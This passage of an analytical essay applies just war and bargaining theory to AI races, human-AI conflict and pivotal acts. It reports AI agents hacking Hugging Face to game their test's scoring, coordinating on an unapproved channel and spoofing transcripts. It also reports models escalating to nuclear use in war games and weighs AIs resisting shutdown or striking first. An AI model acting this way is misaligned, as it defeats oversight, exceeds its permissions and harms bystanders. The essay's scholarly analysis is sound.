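Whether two rivals would accept such a limit depends on how much each would gain by racing alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, regardless of what the other does. In this version, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, yet each ends up sabotaging the other. Root then adds AI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI.

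Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Whether each side wants this can depend on the payoff from racing alone. For example, each country might get 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone is worth 4, each should race whatever the other does. If the risk of losing control cuts that to 2, a country does better by holding back when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

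Fearon thought in 1995 that two states in a trust dilemma should usually be able to solve it by talking. Inspections would also help by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. Neither would solve a prisoner's dilemma, where a government that is sure its rival will hold back has even more reason to race.

So it matters a good deal whether leaders think they could lose control of AI. Katzke and Futerman would say that anyone who believes superintelligence could defeat a superpower's army should also see the danger of losing control of it. But a leader might accept that and still think losing control is very unlikely. For that leader, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation would need penalties as well as trust.

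### What a government would have to try first

Necessity requires a government to try alternatives that have a real chance of working in the time left before it resorts to attack, but not every conceivable one. Four alternatives have received serious attention, and they differ in how long they take and which fears they could calm.

#### Promises of restraint

The leading country could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. In the worked example where war does little damage, it would have to raise *v* from 0.3 to about 0.45 for peace to become the better choice.

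Patell and Guest explain why a public promise would probably not be enough. A promise restrains a leader through the penalty for breaking it, so the penalty has to be larger than anything an aggressive government could gain by waiting until it was dominant and then breaking its word. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, particularly if the deception benefited them, and other countries might be too weak by then to do so.

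They therefore also look for "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for a country to use its advantage in this way. They suggest, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and building hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. Rivals would need a way to check that such measures were real and that nobody could secretly remove them. Some of the more ambitious proposals depend on technology that does not exist.

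Even partly successful reassurance could prevent a war. If a frightened rival started with the one-in-eight estimate from the earlier example, persuading it that the chance of the leader wanting to trample it was one in five, rather than one in two, would cut that estimate to 5 per cent. The reassurance may not have to be permanent, since the rival might expect to catch up. But it is hard to see how the United States could make such a promise convincing while publicly rehearsing strikes on Chinese data centres.

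#### Resilience

A country that is behind can reduce its own fear by making itself harder to dominate. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to protect its AI industry against disruption and to develop ways of countering whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. They take the idea partly from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, who proposes something similar, thinks peace held in that period because each side was certain it could retaliate after being attacked. He thinks MAIM wrongly reverses this by creating a permanent threat to strike first.

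Fearon's model supports the case for resilience. He notes that a declining state would not need to fight now if it could commit itself to fight later instead of giving in. A country that is sure it can survive an attack and hit back comes close to having made that commitment. Resilience also makes the country's own AI projects a less attractive target, and the RAND study that Clark quotes recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" for this reason.

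For resilience to work, defences have to improve as quickly as the threats do, and governments have to start paying for them years before they know what the threats will be. A rival may also mistake hardened data centres for preparations to seize dominance, so the country building them would have to explain their purpose and perhaps let inspectors in. Resilience could limit the damage done by another country's runaway AI, but it would not stop anyone from building one.

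It would help if governments did not see the race to AGI as the only race. A July paper from RAND (2026) compares competition over AI to a pentathlon, with separate contests including military power and the use of AI throughout the economy. It argues that the value of AI will depend on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and other disruption. A leader who believed this would have much less reason to attack a country that had won the first contest.

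#### Verified limits

Limits address the commitment problem most directly, because they stop the balance of power from shifting so far. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to restrict its own growth to avoid being attacked. European powers sometimes did this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a state that gained territory let its rivals take some too.

But an agreement about AI would itself affect who was stronger later. Powell (2006) shows that this can produce the same commitment problem as preventive war, and gives Czechoslovakia's fate at the 1938 Munich conference as an example. Britain and France let Germany take the country's border regions, which left Germany better placed to demand the rest. A government asked to stop its most advanced AI research will similarly want to know what would protect it if the other side resumed first. Both sides would probably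 have to cut back in small, matching steps, so that neither was ever far behind if the deal collapsed.

They would also have to detect cheating. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposes accounting for nearly all of a country's AI computing power, so that little is left for a secret project. The accounting would have to be very thorough. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100 chips and inspectors accounted for 97 per cent of them, the other 30,000 could still perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, some ninety times the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft treaty.

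Brundage would combine this accounting with audits of AI systems and with hardware that could confirm a system had certain properties without revealing its secrets. Secrecy matters because any information that reassures a rival about a data centre may also help the rival sabotage it. Much of the technology still needs work, and past arms control agreements took years to research and negotiate. Some states still cheated, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention.

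This alternative still involves force. Brundage proposes rewarding compliance with access to chips and some of the benefits of AI, and punishing violations with trade restrictions or by switching off chips remotely. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten military action. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the target would have violated a clearly defined standard. As with Article XII, this distinction is much weaker for countries that never accepted the standard.

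#### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Roytburg (2026) calls the September meeting their first AI dialogue in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, although officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. The September meeting took place while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI.

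*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that they also agreed to set up a communication channel and hold the next round of talks in November.

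A communication channel is a modest start, but it is better to have one before a crisis. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, when they had seen why they needed one. The two countries also share an interest, since neither would benefit if the other lost control of its AI.

Talks can do more to clear up misunderstandings than to solve the commitment problem. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, but not that a dominant America would treat China well in ten years. To reassure China about that, the talks would have to lead to limits or guarantees it could check.

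Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value the talks for what they could reveal about China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read these remarks too, and they have little reason to describe their vulnerabilities to a government that is considering how to exploit them.

The diplomats also have to involve the people who would order or advise on an attack. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the September exchange took place during trade and economic consultations. Trade negotiators can set up a hotline, but in an emergency the generals and intelligence chiefs would have to trust the messages sent through it.

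A notification system would depend most on governments being willing to report their own failures. Losing control of a powerful AI counts as a reason for sabotage under MAIM, so a government that expected to be attacked for reporting it would probably keep quiet and try to fix the problem alone. Its rival would then not get the warning it most needed. To get honest reports, the two countries would have to agree that any government that promptly reported an accident and let others verify the shutdown would receive help and not be attacked.

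## Do the same rules hold when an AI system attacks or is attacked?

Just war theory concerns violence between groups of people, so it needs some adjusting when people switch off an AI, when people and an AI fear each other, or when one AI disables another. For example, a government that shuts down its own AI after an accident is not at war with anyone.

### When people disable an AI

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the owner may therefore modify or delete it at will, as software companies routinely do with old versions of their products. A company that withdraws its own faulty model is recalling a product. A regulator that orders the withdrawal is enforcing the law, and the company can usually challenge the order in court. A foreign government that wrecks the same model attacks the company and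 infringes the sovereignty of the country where it operates, however faulty the model was.

An AI that has escaped from its owner is harder to classify. Suppose copies of it are running on hacked servers in a dozen countries. No government is protecting the copies, so an attacker could plead necessity much more easily than after bombing a working data centre. But the servers' owners would probably switch the copies off themselves if told about them, so a government should normally give them that chance before it hacks into machines abroad.

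None of this depends on what happens to the AI itself, which would matter if the AI had interests. As Salib and Goldstein explain, some philosophers think consciousness is enough for having interests, others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and others look for desires or goals. Scientists also disagree about what produces consciousness. A computer might be conscious if consciousness depends on how information flows through a mind, but not if it depends on quantum effects in living brains.

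If an AI does have interests, owning it doesn't entitle someone to do whatever they like to it, just as creating a child doesn't entitle parents to kill it. The maker of a dangerous AI still has a stronger duty than anyone else to stop it, but has to consider what the AI has done. On McMahan's account of liability, an AI that understood what it was doing and planned to kill people might be liable to destruction. An AI that acquired dangerous goals in training, before it could reflect on them, is more like the five-year-old boy in McMahan's example. Society might have to confine the boy but would owe him decent treatment.

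Confining an AI could mean pausing it. A company can stop running a model and keep its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, for as long as it likes. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company. If pausing an AI would remove the danger, deleting it is unnecessary, and therefore wrong if the AI has interests that count morally. The best reason to delete it anyway is that someone might steal the stored weights and run them.

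An attacker who bombs another country's data centre can't just pause the model running there, because the bombs destroy the copies inside. Suppose the site is running a million copies, and there is a one per cent chance that destroying a copy is as bad as killing a person. The bombing would then be as bad, in expectation, as killing 10,000 people, far more than the number in the building. That figure is probably much too high, since a backup elsewhere would preserve everything except what each copy had learned since it started. It would also be odd if a government could protect a data centre by running more copies in it. But even a small chance that the copies matter morally is another reason to prefer a cyberattack that halts the model to a bomb that destroys it.

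### When people and AI systems fear each other

An AI that expects people to delete it has a reason to stop them, and people who know this have a reason to delete it sooner. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses this standoff with the bargaining model that Fearon applied to states. In that model, both sides should prefer a deal to war because war harms them both. The paper assumes that the AIs have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The AIs wouldn't need a government of their own, because they could fight as guerrillas do in a civil war.

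Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If both think the odds are even, each expects to get 40 per cent by fighting, so many possible deals would leave both better off. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 per cent, and no deal can give both sides that much. Such mistakes are likely because nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its odds in a war, and no such war has happened. People might also refuse to believe that software could fight them at all.

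Even if humans and AIs agreed about their odds of winning a conflict, those odds would change. AIs improve as companies spend more on computing, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may learn to improve themselves. That puts humanity in the position of Fearon's declining state, which is tempted to attack early, and the AIs, expecting this, may strike first. An off-switch doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that accepted one would give people the power to break every other part of the bargain.

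Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect limits that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side has something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein's remedies include measuring better what AIs can do, limiting how fast they improve, and giving them things that an enemy could agree to spare. He suggests that AIs might have their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. But he also suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they would struggle to unite against people, and giving them rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries. A separate territory seems likely to undo this,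 because it could lead systems from competing companies to see themselves as one side when they otherwise might never have done so.

Salib and Goldstein's more detailed proposal begins with a game in which humans and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything that would permanently keep the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining the AI counts.

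| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI makes little difference, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

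Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more powerful, and it would benefit AIs only by making people worse off. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property, as companies can. An AI might then develop a vaccine in return for computing time, which would leave both sides better off. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

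That total assumes that a trade years from now is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein think that without this assumption, the two sides would generally just need more trades. But if each trade is worth over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. With one trade a day, the two sides could discount the future by nearly 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace. An AI that saw an even chance of people repealing its rights within a year would discount the future by far more than that, and would attack. The figures are only illustrative, and real trades might be worth much more, but the rights would have to look very secure to make anyone safer.

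Peace is not guaranteed even if trade is worth more than victory, because an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking first than by waiting. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and argue that visible legal rights would help each side expect the other to cooperate. Their proposal would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, which is an improvement because talking and inspections can then help.

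A more basic objection is that an AI could use its earnings to become strong enough to attack safely. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a far more capable AI might want to keep trading, as a busy tax lawyer might pay an accountant to do her tax return although she could do it faster herself. They admit that trade would no longer prevent an attack if the AI ran short of something people need to live, such as energy, and valued it more than people's work. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. An ambitious AI may want these rights most, and Goldstein writes in his own paper that no obvious compromise over self-improvement is possible.

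Salib and Goldstein argue convincingly that leaving an AI with nothing to lose is dangerous, but less convincingly that contracts would remove the danger. A promise to pause AIs instead of deleting them would be an easier first step. People would give up almost nothing by keeping it, so an AI would have more reason to believe it than a promise never to switch it off. It would do little to reassure an AI whose goals could not be postponed.

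### Pivotal acts

In the remaining case, an AI disables a rival AI. If a government orders the attack, the usual conditions apply. But some people have proposed that a developer should use its own AI to stop everyone else's.

Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is an AI that melts every advanced AI chip in the world. He offers it to illustrate how much power such an act would need, not as a plan. One argument for a pivotal act is that building a safe AI does not stop a careless competitor from building an unsafe one a year later. Governments might also take too long to agree on a ban, and it might be easier to make an AI safe enough for one limited task than to make one that people could trust with everything.

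The researcher Andrew Critch argued against such plans in a 2022 essay. A company that intends to shut down all its competitors by force gives them, and every government, a reason to fear it. Its own staff also have to be comfortable with seizing that much power. Critch would rather AI developers produce evidence of the danger that persuades legitimate institutions to act. Under MAIM, rivals are supposed to sabotage bids for dominance. A company planning a pivotal act would be making such a bid, so the plan could provoke the attack it was meant to make unnecessary.

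To justify the act, the developer would also have to be confident that its own AI was safe enough to attack the whole world's computers, while believing that nobody else could build a safe one in time. Developers have an obvious motive to believe both. Suppose ten developers could carry out a pivotal act that would in fact be a disaster, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If their errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it applies even if all ten mean well.

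Melting the world's AI chips would also be an attack on every country that has any, including all the nuclear powers, and on every hospital and bank that depends on them. Anyone defending this would have to argue that extinction is otherwise very likely and that no treaty could prevent it. Someone who believed both could reasonably think the damage proportionate, but would still have to explain why a private company should decide this for everyone.

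An AI might also attack its rivals without being asked to. A. Nobody, the pseudonymous author of a speculative 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this is close to inevitable. A. Nobody argues that a single AI built to destroy other AIs would force all the rest to strike first, and that people might see only the unexplained failure of some advanced systems. A. Nobody compares this to the spread of nuclear weapons, but the comparison rather undermines the argument, because nuclear-armed states have feared one another for decades without any of them launching a nuclear first strike. An AI that attacked would risk missing a backup and revealing itself to its rival and to people who could switch it off.

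### How models have behaved

There is no public evidence of an AI attacking a rival AI to stop it from becoming dangerous, but researchers have tested how models behave in simulated wars. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries and found that several tended to escalate conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

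Payne (2026) ran longer games at King's College London for *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose their actions at the same time from a list of 30 that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

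| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages seem to rest on only 14 appearances by each model, so a single game changes a model's percentage by seven points. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with a simulated accident, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini started its all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. No model ever chose one of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

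In the finding closest to preventive action, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This looks like last-window reasoning, since a losing player with one turn left has no later chance to recover. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 then misjudged it badly. Renic argues that deciding whether to use limited force depends heavily on judging whether it will escalate, and these games give little reason to leave that judgement to a model.

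In Payne's games, the models played states in crises over territory, alliances and survival, among other things, and none had to decide whether to sabotage a rival's AI. The models also knew only what the game told them, and nobody would have died if they were wrong. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that no political leader is likely to hand a nuclear decision to an AI or follow its advice against their own judgement. That is a good reason not to treat the games as forecasts of nuclear war, but it applies less to cyberattacks, which leaders may be much more willing to delegate.

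More alarmingly, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside any war game, and the company did not know it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

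*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that the investigators concluded the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored. The agents were not trying to harm a competitor. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, says that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. At least one agent judged another agent's conduct malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

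The incident supports Goldstein's claim that AIs could act together without a government. It also shows that hundreds of agents would attack an outside company for a trivial purpose without anyone's permission, and an AI that thought it was preventing a catastrophe would have a much better reason to attack. But the incident is not evidence that an AI will strike a rival in self-defence, or that it fears rivals at all, because Hugging Face was a bystander that happened to be useful.

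### Could an AI claim self-defence?

An AI that guards a company's network needs no special permission to block an intruder, because its owner gave it that job. But the job doesn't give it the right to disable the intruder's own system, which would mean using force on someone else's property, perhaps in another country.

If an AI has no interests, it has no moral claim to self-defense and can only protect its owner's property on the owner's behalf. If it does have interests, it might have a right to resist another AI that was trying to destroy it. It would have a much weaker claim against people who wanted to pause it because they reasonably thought it was dangerous. An innocent person whom the police arrest on good evidence may protest and call a lawyer, but may not injure the officers, because a court can correct the mistake later. People could likewise correct a mistaken pause by restarting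 the AI. An innocent AI facing deletion would have a more serious complaint, because no one could correct that mistake.

Defence of others is the strongest ground an AI could have for acting alone. The traditional view reserves the authority to wage war for states, but stopping a murder is not waging war, and nobody needs permission to do it. Suppose an AI discovers that a rival system will release a deadly virus in ten minutes, and no one answers its calls. If its evidence is good and it can stop the release without hurting anyone, it would be unreasonable to make it wait for permission.

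This exception is hard to extend to preventive action. A rule for one AI is also a rule for all its copies. Suppose each of 10,000 copies is allowed to attack when it sees a grave enough threat, and each misjudges such a case once in 10,000 times. Whenever all of them face the decision, one on average will attack by mistake. People would also struggle to check an AI's reasons afterwards. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR's investigators examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed, so even a full record of what an AI wrote may be poor evidence of why it acted.

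Necessity is the greater obstacle to justifying an attack by an AI. If a rival project is weeks from completion, the AI has weeks to alert people, even if it thinks thousands of times faster than they do, and alerting them is less harmful than attacking. AI Frontiers notes that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and that an American defence law calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions. Neither covers a cyberattack on a data centre, so governments would have to adopt a separate rule requiring an AI to get human approval before it attacks a system that is not yet doing harm. If the people it alerts review the evidence and decide against an attack, the AI has no more right to overrule them than an intelligence analyst would.
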